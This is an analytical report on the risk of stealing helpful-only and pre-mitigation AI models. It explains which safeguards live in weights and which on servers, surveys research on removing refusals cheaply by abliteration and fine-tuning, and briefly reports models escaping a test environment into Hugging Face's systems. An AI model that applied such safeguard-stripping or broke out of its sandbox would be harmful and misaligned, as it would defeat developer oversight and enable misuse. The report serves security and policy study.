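# Theft of helpful-only and pre-mitigation AI models

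## What are helpful-only models, and why do developers keep them?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text and code and, in recent versions, carries out long tasks on a computer. Its abilities depend mostly on its weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. The largest models have many billions of them. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's servers, permission or knowledge. For this reason, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to their strongest models over the internet, keep the weights to themselves.

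AI developers release models that decline some requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. They also keep versions of the same models that do not decline, which they call "helpful-only". They make these versions deliberately, chiefly because they cannot find out how much a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them. A thief who took a helpful-only version would have a model that the general public cannot use. How much worse this would be than stealing the released model, if at all, depends on where the refusals come from.

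### How a model comes to refuse

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, lists the sources of that text as public web pages, data bought or obtained from third parties, paid contractors, users who had opted in, and material Anthropic generated itself. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's training and safety tests. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It already has most of the knowledge, including whatever chemistry or malware the text contained, but it makes a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with another question, as if continuing an exam paper.

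Post-training turns this predictor into something people can use. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then rewards the answers that human raters, or models standing in for them, prefer. This includes refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. Anthropic's documents mostly use the slightly broader term "harmlessness training", which includes refusals. Refusal training changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so a copy of the weights includes the refusals.

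Data filtering also affects the weights, because the model never learns the material that the developer removes from the training text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes filters that reduce personal information and harmful or sensitive content, and gives sexual material involving minors as the example. It does not mention weapons science, though its wording is broad enough to include it.

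All the other safeguards run on the developer's servers, beside the model. The main one is the classifier, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks any that look dangerous. For Sol and Terra, the two larger models of the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI added classifiers that read the numbers inside the network as the model writes and can stop an answer partway through. Other automated systems search many conversations for patterns that no single exchange would show. OpenAI also acts against individual accounts and reserves the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity uses for vetted customers.

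Anthropic has similar safeguards. Its October 2024 plan, which remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), includes checks on who gets access, real-time classifiers, and slower monitoring in which a cheaper model flags suspicious traffic for a stronger one to examine. It also includes a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The standing instructions that a company places before each conversation are another safeguard of this kind. In July 2026 tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from Anthropic's own website than without them.

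A copy of the weights contains none of these programs, account records or instructions. Whoever steals the file leaves them behind.

### Four things that go by similar names

A pre-mitigation model is a model before its developer has added some or all of its safeguards. A helpful-only model is one kind. Writers use both terms, along with "low-refusal" and "guardrail-free", for at least four different things, which differ in what a thief could steal.

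A base model has had neither safety training nor training as an assistant. It does not refuse requests on principle, but it does not reliably follow them, so a thief would have to do the post-training himself.

A helpful-only model, in the strict sense, has had assistant training but lacks harmlessness training. Anthropic defines its helpful-only versions of Opus 4.6 as models from which it removed "safeguards and other harmlessness training". A product usually doesn't pass through a helpful-only stage during its development. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may train a model for several aims at once, including refusal, so the model is never both fully capable and not yet refusing. In that case, the developer has to build the helpful-only version separately for testing.

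GPT-5.6-Cyber is a different kind of model, with extra training that makes it refuse less in one field. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI built it on GPT-5.6 Sol to find unknown software flaws and write the code that exploits them, and offers it only in the higher tier of a vetted programme for security professionals. In OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5.6-Cyber took on 95 percent of advanced requests of this type, compared with 1.5 percent for ordinary Sol and 2 percent for the version that defenders get in the programme's other tier, Daybreak Blue, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). These figures measure willingness, not the quality of the resulting attacks. The release shows that a company may sell a model with far fewer refusals under access controls, so weights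 of this kind need not be confined to a testing team.

The fourth thing is the released model with its classifiers off. Its weights are the same as the product's, so it still refuses whatever it was trained to refuse. OpenAI runs its published tests of disallowed content on GPT-5.6 in this condition to see how the model behaves without the safeguards that surround it in the product. There is no separate weights file to steal, so the danger is that someone gains unauthorized access to this configuration on the developer's own servers.

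Real test set-ups can combine changes to a model's behaviour with the removal of safeguards on the server. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) described the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", and said it had run them without the classifiers it uses in production. It did not explain how it had reduced the refusals. Further training would have produced a separate set of weights, but instructions alone would not. Transformer's news article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* called the models "guardrail-free", a term that leaves unclear whether separate weights exist. The Next Web reports that OpenAI denies GPT-5.6-Cyber played any part in the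 breach.

### What the companies disclose about them

Of the two companies, Anthropic discloses more about variants. While training Opus 4.6, it saved snapshots, copies of the model at different moments, and tested three groups of them for dangerous capabilities: several with broad safety training, several helpful-only, and the final candidate for release. Some snapshots did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions, others on cyberattacks or on working autonomously. To be cautious, Anthropic counted the best score that any snapshot achieved. The released model may therefore not be the best of the family at a given dangerous task, though Anthropic does not report how large the gaps were.

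The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model released only to a small group of partners, gives a better idea of how much such a version is used. It describes a "helpful only" version "which does not include any safeguards". The automated tests used several versions, but the slow tests with human participants all used a helpful-only model from an earlier snapshot. Anthropic chose that snapshot partly because automated scores suggested that its risk-relevant capabilities were similar to those of the released model.

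In one of these slow tests, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours within three days to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 kinds of critical failure, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure. The twelve people who worked with the helpful-only Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such failures, and the ten who worked with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The groups were small, so these averages should be treated with some caution. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect one would leave much difficult laboratory work. The testing also matters for theft because a helpful-only version of Anthropic's most capable model at the time was running and in use by a dozen trial participants and more than a dozen expert testers.

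In the cards, Anthropic mentions "multiple" helpful-only versions but does not state the exact number, how many copies of each it holds, on which machines, or for how long. Their form is also unclear. A helpful-only model could be a complete second set of weights, or a much smaller file of changes that engineers apply to the ordinary weights when needed. A thief could not use the small file without the ordinary weights. OpenAI has disclosed what it did with one model, the unreleased prototype, which it deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers after the Hugging Face breach. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, but they file those reports privately with a state office. "There's no way to know from the outside," Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Transformer.

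### What they are for

The main use of helpful-only models is capability testing. According to OpenAI, ordinary Sol declines 98.5 percent of those advanced cyber requests, so a tester would learn almost nothing about whether it could have done the work. Biology testers face the same obstacle. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that SecureBio, an outside group, tested a version of Sol without guardrails, which scored 68.3 percent on a test of advanced bioengineering knowledge, compared with 59.7 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.5.

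Outright refusals are easy to spot, but a model might also answer badly on purpose or hold back a little, and it would then just get a low score. Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for this, according to a passage of the model's card quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests, some from a helpful-only snapshot and the others from the final model and two partly trained ones, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade each for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. This is alignment research (the study of whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend), but the helpful-only version was only one of several points of comparison. There is less evidence that alignment researchers routinely need such versions than that capability testers do.

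Red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker, can test whether a released product's safeguards hold or, with a helpful-only model, what an attacker would gain if they failed. In the Mythos Preview exercise, virologists, chemists and other specialists tried to plan catastrophic attacks with a helpful-only model and scored its help from 0 to 4. Refusals would have made those scores meaningless. The median score was 2, for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and no one gave a 4, for insights that only a handful of world-leading specialists could supply.

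People also say that developers keep helpful-only models to train classifiers. A classifier learns to recognise dangerous answers from examples, which a model that refuses will not write. Anthropic's published plan for its classifiers lists monitoring, bug bounties, incident response and red-teaming as the sources of new data, and does not mention helpful-only models. But red-teaming with a helpful-only model would produce such examples, so the plan's data may still include them.

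### The case for publishing both sets of results

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argued in a March 2025 paper that companies should test every frontier model both before and after adding safeguards, and report both results. Either result alone can mislead. The score before safeguards estimates the harm an adversary could do with unrestricted access, but doesn't show whether the safeguards work. The score after safeguards is only a lower bound on the possible harm, because testers cannot try every jailbreak that someone will later invent.

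They argue that the company's decision should depend on both results. If a model has no dangerous capabilities and refuses reliably, the company can offer it over the internet and can probably even publish the weights. If it lacks the capabilities but refuses poorly, release may still be safe, and the company has learned that it must improve its safeguards before the next, stronger model. If it has dangerous capabilities and refuses reliably, the company may deploy it on its own servers, but it should not give the weights to anyone outside and should invest in preventing their theft. If it has dangerous capabilities and refuses poorly, the company should not deploy it until it has better safeguards.

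Theft is a particular concern when a model has dangerous capabilities but refuses harmful requests well. The refusals make the product acceptable, but they don't protect the weights, which depend entirely on security for protection.

Bowen and colleagues found that almost no companies published test results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without specifying how often it refused, and Meta described some models as running "without guardrails" although they still refused requests. They proposed a common definition, under which a pre-mitigation model should comply with every request it is able to fulfil, and mandatory disclosure to approved government bodies. Reporting has improved somewhat since. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported both kinds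 of result for a test of running an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary skill, and the fully trained model refused.

The proposed reporting rule would require every frontier developer to keep a version of its model without safeguards, at least for the weeks of testing. Bowen and colleagues themselves warn that a security breach could hand over pre-mitigation weights directly, a risk they consider "particularly acute" for organisations that keep several versions or retain such weights for research. I think the rule is still defensible because careful developers need this version for their own tests anyway, but it would need a companion rule on storage and deletion.

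### A stand-in for the stolen model

Anthropic tested models without refusals partly because a model's weights could be stolen. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary framework that ties the company's precautions to what its models can do, covered elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do. It said testers should "assume that jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities" and therefore use models without harmlessness training or other mechanisms that could hide a dangerous capability. At a minimum, they were to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) so that it followed instructions, used tools and seldom refused. They were also to consider what a realistic attacker could add with expert prompting and extra software.

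In one footnote, Anthropic allows a margin in case someone steals the model in the months after testing and improves it past a danger threshold. In another, it refers to the "likely ease of bypassing or removing safeguards via fine-tuning" and accepts that its standard for resisting misuse may be impossible to meet once someone has the weights.

In these passages, the helpful-only model serves as a stand-in for a stolen one. A thief who copied the released weights would not get the classifiers, which stay on Anthropic's servers, and could train away the refusals. The result would be roughly the model the testers had already examined. Testing the helpful-only version is therefore a way to estimate the harm a theft could cause before one happens.

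The helpful-only test model represents jailbroken models as well as stolen ones, since a successful jailbreak also gets an outsider past the refusals. For the policy's threshold on helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic thought jailbreaks were the more likely way for large numbers of people to use an unguarded model. The test model only approximates what a thief would have, because a clumsy thief would end up with a worse model and a patient one with specialist data might improve on it. Anthropic concedes in the policy that such later improvements are very difficult to estimate.

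Anthropic does not mention in that clause that the helpful-only version it uses to simulate a theft could itself be stolen. If removing refusals is as easy as Anthropic assumes in the footnote, a thief who takes this version instead of the released one only saves some effort. If it is hard, stealing the helpful-only version is more dangerous than the theft it was meant to simulate, because the thief no longer has to remove the refusals.

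Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer includes the instruction to test without harmlessness training. Anthropic still commits to publishing capability evaluations, now in Risk Reports every three to six months. The policy also still addresses theft, recommending for the more serious thresholds that developers make a strong argument that attackers could not cause catastrophe through "stolen or modified model weights". At the threshold for automated research, where AI systems do the work of large teams of scientists, the argument must also account for internal tools "less restricted than product surfaces". The document comes no closer than this to naming helpful-only models as a separate risk. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following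 them on its own.

Anthropic's policy no longer requires it to make helpful-only versions of its models, but the company still uses them. It published the Mythos Preview card under the rewritten policy, and its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that it again used a helpful-only version for the influence-campaign test. Version 3.4 of the policy has no rule on how long to keep such a version.

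## Which protections stay on a stolen released model, and what does it cost to remove them?

A stolen model keeps the effects of its refusal training and data filtering, but the other safeguards stay on the developer's servers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the developer needs over the place where the model runs, and a thief leaves behind those that need the most. The paper is about open-weight models, but the same applies to stolen ones because someone other than the developer runs them too.

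| Safeguard | Where it sits | After a theft of the released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Separate programs on the developer's servers | Gone |
| Account checks and bans | The developer's customer records | Gone |
| Monitoring and fixes for jailbreaks | The developer's servers | Gone, and later fixes never reach the copy |
| Standing safety instructions | Text placed before each conversation | Gone, unless the thief chooses to supply them |
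| Refusal training | The weights | Still there until the thief removes it |
| Data filtering | The weights, as missing knowledge | Still there, and the thief would have to teach the model what it lacks |

The loss of monitoring also weakens the refusals that remain. A thief can search for jailbreaks without risking the ban a customer would face on the developer's servers, and the developer can't block the ones that work on the stolen copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, attackers may also be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A thief could presumably use a stolen copy the same way to attack the hosted product.

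Some thieves would therefore not need to alter the model. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, describes a test of 27 models in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal. His team graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism, asking each question once and without a jailbreak. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of cases they warned about the danger and then answered anyway. Compliance rose from 17 percent when the stated reason was an explicit wish to do harm to 42 percent when only that reason was changed to research. Most of the models were open-weight, and Claude was among the safest, so a thief with a Claude model would probably meet firmer refusals than these averages suggest.

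Removing a model's refusals does not undo data filtering. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it had left cyber-related material out of the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent and a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody has independently verified those scores. If they are right, someone who removed every refusal from K3.1 Pro would still start from the lower score.

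### What a thief of Fable 5 would hold

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of critical software. In their system card, Anthropic confirms that Fable 5 "has the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5" and that the difference is additional safeguards.

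Those safeguards are classifiers that react to topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, to attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and to work on building frontier AI. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers one goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the app notifies the user. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits. Where the classifiers do not trigger, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 score about the same.

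Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5, the "safer" product, would therefore hold Mythos 5. Anthropic's testers concluded that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible, but only customers face that difficulty. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons. The company judged that the model falls short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

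The thief would still not have a helpful-only model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both respond to harmful requests much as its previous models did, so the shared weights still contain trained refusals. Anthropic also reports separate tests of a helpful-only version in the same card. Mythos 5 would probably refuse a thief more often on some subjects than on others. Anthropic offers it to people who defend software, and they need help with attacks to stop them, so training it to refuse most of that work would make little sense.

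### Why refusals come off cheaply

Refusal training changes rather little in a model that already has nearly all its knowledge. A model converts a request into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. Researchers have found that an idea or tendency often corresponds to a "direction", a pattern in which many of these numbers shift together.

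In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found such a direction for refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) recounts that they showed, in 13 chat models, that the direction causes refusal. Adding it to a model's activity made the model refuse, and removing it largely stopped refusals. Anyone who has the weights can make the removal permanent by editing them so that the model no longer produces activity along that direction. This is called abliteration, from "ablation" and "obliteration", and it needs no further training.

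The other way to remove a model's protections is to fine-tune it on examples of compliance. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakened them. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues have proposed one explanation, that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

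Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification, since later researchers have found several directions connected with it. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) found that refusal is spread widely across the layers in the largest models. Some developers are trying to build refusals that survive tampering, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) gives evidence that the current versions leave the underlying knowledge accessible.

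### How the price has fallen

The best-known early result is from 2023. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned what was then Meta's strongest open-weight chat model, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights). They used one GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models, and spent less than $200 including its rental. The original model refused 618 of 783 harmful requests (78.9 percent), while the fine-tuned version refused 3 (0.4 percent). Its scores on two tests of general ability barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.63 and from 0.82 to 0.83. They counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so an evasive or useless answer could pass as compliance.

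The $200 price was already low in 2023, and since then the work has mostly come to require less skill and time. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3, a later Meta model, in under ten minutes "without any specialist hardware", according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about lethal doses of a poison. But Llama 3.3 had fairly weak safeguards to begin with. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 complied with dangerous requests much more often than the other models in its family, even before it was altered.

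The tool's developer told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He also said that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 stripped models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. These figures are his own. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports a separate count by National Public Radio, which found over 6,000 abliterated models listed on Hugging Face in 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. The number of distinct models may not have grown tenfold, since people upload many variants of the popular ones, but the increase in listings shows how routine removing safeguards has become.

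Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests models for AI developers, told National Public Radio that removing a model's protections once took a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. That can only be true of small models, because Lermen and his co-authors needed 70 to 80 gigabytes of GPU memory for a 70-billion-parameter model, far more than such a laptop has.

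### How much danger the refusals were holding back

Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure how much a thief gains by removing a model's safeguards, which the cost of removal doesn't show. They call this gain the safety gap and define it as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. A model has a high effective dangerous capability if it answers dangerous questions instead of refusing and its answers are correct.

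A direct test would need a set of dangerous questions with expert answers, which nobody could safely publish. The researchers therefore measured willingness and knowledge separately, then multiplied the two figures. For willingness, they had another model generate 283 questions about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks, and counted how often each tested model complied. For knowledge, they used a published set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions that test related expertise. They read each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the four options, so that refusals would not affect this measure.

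They did this for five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen 2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the models' protections by fine-tuning and, where they could, by abliteration. One round of fine-tuning used 51 harmful requests paired with full answers, to imitate a deliberate attacker. Others used only safe examples, to see what a well-meaning user might do by accident.

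Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous biology requests, while versions with the safeguards removed complied with up to 95 percent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' biology knowledge, which rose steadily with size, from about 55 percent correct for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest. The product of compliance and accuracy stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models at every size, but grew with model size for the stripped ones. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

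Suppose that stripping raises compliance from 5 to 95 percent whatever the size of the model. The product then rises from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest Llama model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The gap between the guarded and stripped versions widens from about 0.5 to about 0.77 because the larger model has more knowledge that refusals were blocking. Developers who tested only the guarded models would see almost no increase in danger as the models grew.

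On this measure, a fully compliant model that knew nothing would still score about 0.25 by guessing among the four options. This makes the small stripped models look more dangerous than they are. It also hides some of the growth, because the largest model scores twice as high as the smallest when only the score above guessing is counted. A more serious weakness is that nobody checked whether the answers to the dangerous questions were correct. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless substitutes.

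Their eight GPUs could not handle the largest model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama, with the standard toolkit, so they fine-tuned a compressed copy and did not try abliteration on it. The top of the curve therefore depends on one model and one method.

### What stripping does to the rest of the model

Removing a model's protections can also make the model worse, depending on the method. In the safety-gap study, fine-tuning made answers to harmless trivia questions worse by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in the larger models. Abliteration made almost no difference. The multiple-choice scores did not show the damage from fine-tuning, so a check of knowledge alone would have missed it.

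Halloran (2026) compared the two approaches more fully in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, using six small open models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. Three were ordinary chat models and three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He removed each model's safeguards in two ways, by retraining it on data that included harmful examples and by editing its weights directly.

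Retraining reduced refusals more on three of the six models and editing did on the other three, but neither was thorough. One chat model went from refusing 98.4 percent of harmful requests to refusing 9.9 percent after editing, while one reasoning model only went from 81.2 to 70.6 percent. Retraining had much worse side effects. Averaged over tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, it lowered the models' performance by 13.4 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for editing. In a test of summarising long conversations, the retrained models' rate of factual errors rose by an average of 41 percentage points, while the edited models' rate fell slightly.

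Retraining did the most damage to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose score for following instructions fell from 79.9 to 30.9 and whose score on a broad exam of academic knowledge fell from 68.3 to 58.1. Editing the same model left those scores at 80.3 and 68.2. Retraining also made three of the six models less helpful in cyberattacks than they had been with their refusals intact, so a thief who retrains a model badly could end up with a worse one than he stole. Lermen and his co-authors retrained a much larger model in 2023 with no measurable loss, so the thief's skill seems to matter a good deal.

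Editing a model to remove its refusals can also change its optimism and confidence. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Aleksander Fafuła, 2026) compared market predictions that original and stripped models from two families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, made from identical evidence. In both families, the stripped models bet on rising prices more often, by 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points, and used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own forecasts. Abliteration made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident, which suggests that the side effects depend on the model and are hard to predict. No version, stripped or not, beat a coin flip, so the results show changes in the models' tendencies but do not show a loss of skill. Someone who relied on a stripped model to plan something difficult might still get overly optimistic advice.

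These tests mostly used short questions and small models. A frontier model's most worrying abilities lie in long tasks, such as working through a network over many hours, where small errors of judgement can accumulate. Multiple-choice scores before and after removing the protections are weak evidence of how the removal affects performance on such tasks.

### Whether this holds for the largest models

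Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones a thief would want. Hadley writes in CTC Sentinel that stripping protections is uncertain at frontier scale, gets harder as models grow, and often makes the model perform worse. He also notes that people have stripped protections from large open-weight models within days of their release.

He cites Hadetskyi and colleagues for the first and last of his cautions, but their results support only the first. They work at Cracken AI, a security company that wants models without refusals for authorised hacking, and they applied one fixed form of abliteration to 24 open models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. Size did not predict how far a model's refusal rate fell. The rate fell by 38.9 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 1.4 in the 14-billion-parameter version. It fell by 22.8 points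 in Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, and not at all in the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large. The developer's method of safety training was a better predictor.

The results on damage conflict with Hadley. Scores on the same kind of academic exam that Halloran used fell by at most 2.8 percentage points, and all but one model's score changed by 0.6 points or less. The exam can't show whether the models got worse at long or difficult work, but the scores give no sign of a penalty that grows with model size.

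Hadetskyi and colleagues tried to make the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 stop refusing cybersecurity requests while still refusing others. Its cybersecurity refusals fell from 100 to 7 percent on their own test, but only from 88 to 51 percent on a set drawn from established benchmarks. The model complied less as requests moved further from the examples they had worked with, partly because they were trying to leave its other refusals in place. They mention that publicly available "uncensored" copies of Kimi K2 refuse only 0 to 20 percent of requests in every field. They also concede that other tools can remove refusals from the models that resisted their method, though only by removing them on all topics, which a thief would not mind.

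The whole study, with 24 models at six strengths each, took about 600 GPU-hours on a machine with eight GPUs, which would cost a few thousand dollars at rental prices of a few dollars an hour. Fine-tuning is similarly inexpensive. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises an April 2026 evaluation in which researchers from several institutions reduced Kimi K2.5's refusals on standard tests from 100 to 5 percent, using less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of an expert's time. Kimi K2.5 belongs to the same trillion-parameter line as K2, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The budget is two and a half times the 2023 budget, for a model with roughly fourteen times as many parameters.

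Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published its weights on July 27, 2026, and Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That fits on an inexpensive disk, but running the model takes far more hardware than a home computer has. The eight GPUs that Hadetskyi and colleagues used had a total of 1.1 terabytes of memory, too little to hold K3 in full. Hadley calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". One person with the right machines could remove the protections from such a model and offer it as an online service from a country that tolerates it, and the customers would not need those machines themselves.

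The barrier is also mostly to using the model at all, whether or not it refuses requests. Lermen and his co-authors needed the same amount of memory to retrain their model as to run it, and editing a model directly takes less computation than retraining it. A thief who can run a stolen frontier model therefore already has most of what he needs to remove its protections. A thief who can't run it gains nothing from the weights until he finds someone who can.

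Before K3's weights were public, Hadley wrote that nobody outside the company could tell how the model would behave without its safeguards. For some purposes, there may have been little protection to remove. He reports that the hosted version's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits when British and American government testers tried it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares recent releases in four open model families with their predecessors, and its subtitle gives the answer as "Not Uniformly".

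Hadley wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before they publish weights, and he knows of no major release that came with such a test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a similar one. OpenAI staff imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the larger of the two open models to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and the result stayed below the level that OpenAI calls High. The test measured dangerous ability rather than how easily refusals can be removed, and a 120-billion-parameter model from 2025 is now some way behind the frontier. Still, it shows that a developer can run this kind of trial on its own weights and publish the outcome.

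No outsider can repeat the trial on Claude or OpenAI's strongest models without the weights. The nearest evidence is an experiment on GPT-4o, an older closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. Halloran reports that Bowen and other researchers got past OpenAI's checks on training data and reduced the model's refusals on standard tests by as much as 95.8 percent. Its refusals were evidently as easy to remove as those of the open models. Refusals may be harder to remove from newer closed models, but their developers have had less reason than open-weight developers to make removal difficult, because they rely on classifiers to protect the product and on secrecy to protect the weights.

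## What does a ready-made helpful-only model offer beyond a stripped copy?

A thief can use a stolen helpful-only model at once, but would first have to remove the refusals from a stolen released model. Doing so has taken a few hundred dollars and some hours of an expert's time, even for very large open models. The stripped copy is sometimes nearly as good as the company's helpful-only model and sometimes much worse, though the company's model can have faults of its own.

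### Who does the stripping

OpenAI made a helpful-only version of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by further training an almost finished copy. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version refused almost no unsafe requests. With a little tuning, it also kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In this case, the developer's helpful-only model was itself a stripped copy. The staff who stripped it worked for OpenAI and had the company's software. Thieves with similar skills could probably do as well, and stealing the ready-made version would save them time but offer little else.

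Other attempts to strip refusals have been less thorough. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) is about models for court work, such as translating and summarising, where needless refusals get in the way. The researchers abliterated a model to stop those refusals, then tested it on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The original model gave harmful answers to 14.5 percent of the requests, and the abliterated copy to 55.5 percent. A publicly available copy of the same model, abliterated by someone else, reached 82.5 percent. The researchers were not aiming for full compliance, so a thief would probably remove more of the refusals than they did, but the two copies show how much results from the same technique can vary.

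Their copy scored within a point of the original on general knowledge and instruction-following, but lost 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The original model also toned down the content of 12.3 percent of its summaries, compared with 3.7 percent after abliteration. A model can therefore tone down its output without refusing, and a thief who counted only refusals would miss this.

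A thief who strips a model's refusals can find any that remain by asking harmful questions, and can then try again. Lost ability is harder to notice, because someone who cannot judge whether a laboratory protocol is sound cannot judge whether stripping has made the model's protocols worse. A company's own helpful-only model has an advantage here if the company has published test results for it, however the model was made. Anthropic has published the scores its helpful-only snapshots earned with expert testers, so a thief who stole one of those would know roughly what to expect from it.

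### Helpful-only models made elsewhere

Two groups outside the leading American companies have made helpful-only models and published the results. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) converted ten open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI into versions that refused between 0 and 3 percent of 100 harmful requests. Before conversion, DeepSeek-R1-0528 refused 85 percent and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open model, refused 99 percent. Zhao and Dong were the only two authors, and they describe their recipe as relatively simple.

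They also describe the loss of ability as minor, but some models' scores fell by more than that suggests. The converted DeepSeek model scored about the same on following instructions (71.9 before, 70.1 after) and graduate-level science (75.5 and 76.3), but its mathematics score fell from 93.1 to 84.4. The converted gpt-oss-20b did slightly better at mathematics than the original but lost 12.5 points on following instructions. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 6 points in science and almost 12 in mathematics. The mathematics test has only 64 problems, so the DeepSeek model's drop amounts to five or six problems, and some of these changes may be due to chance.

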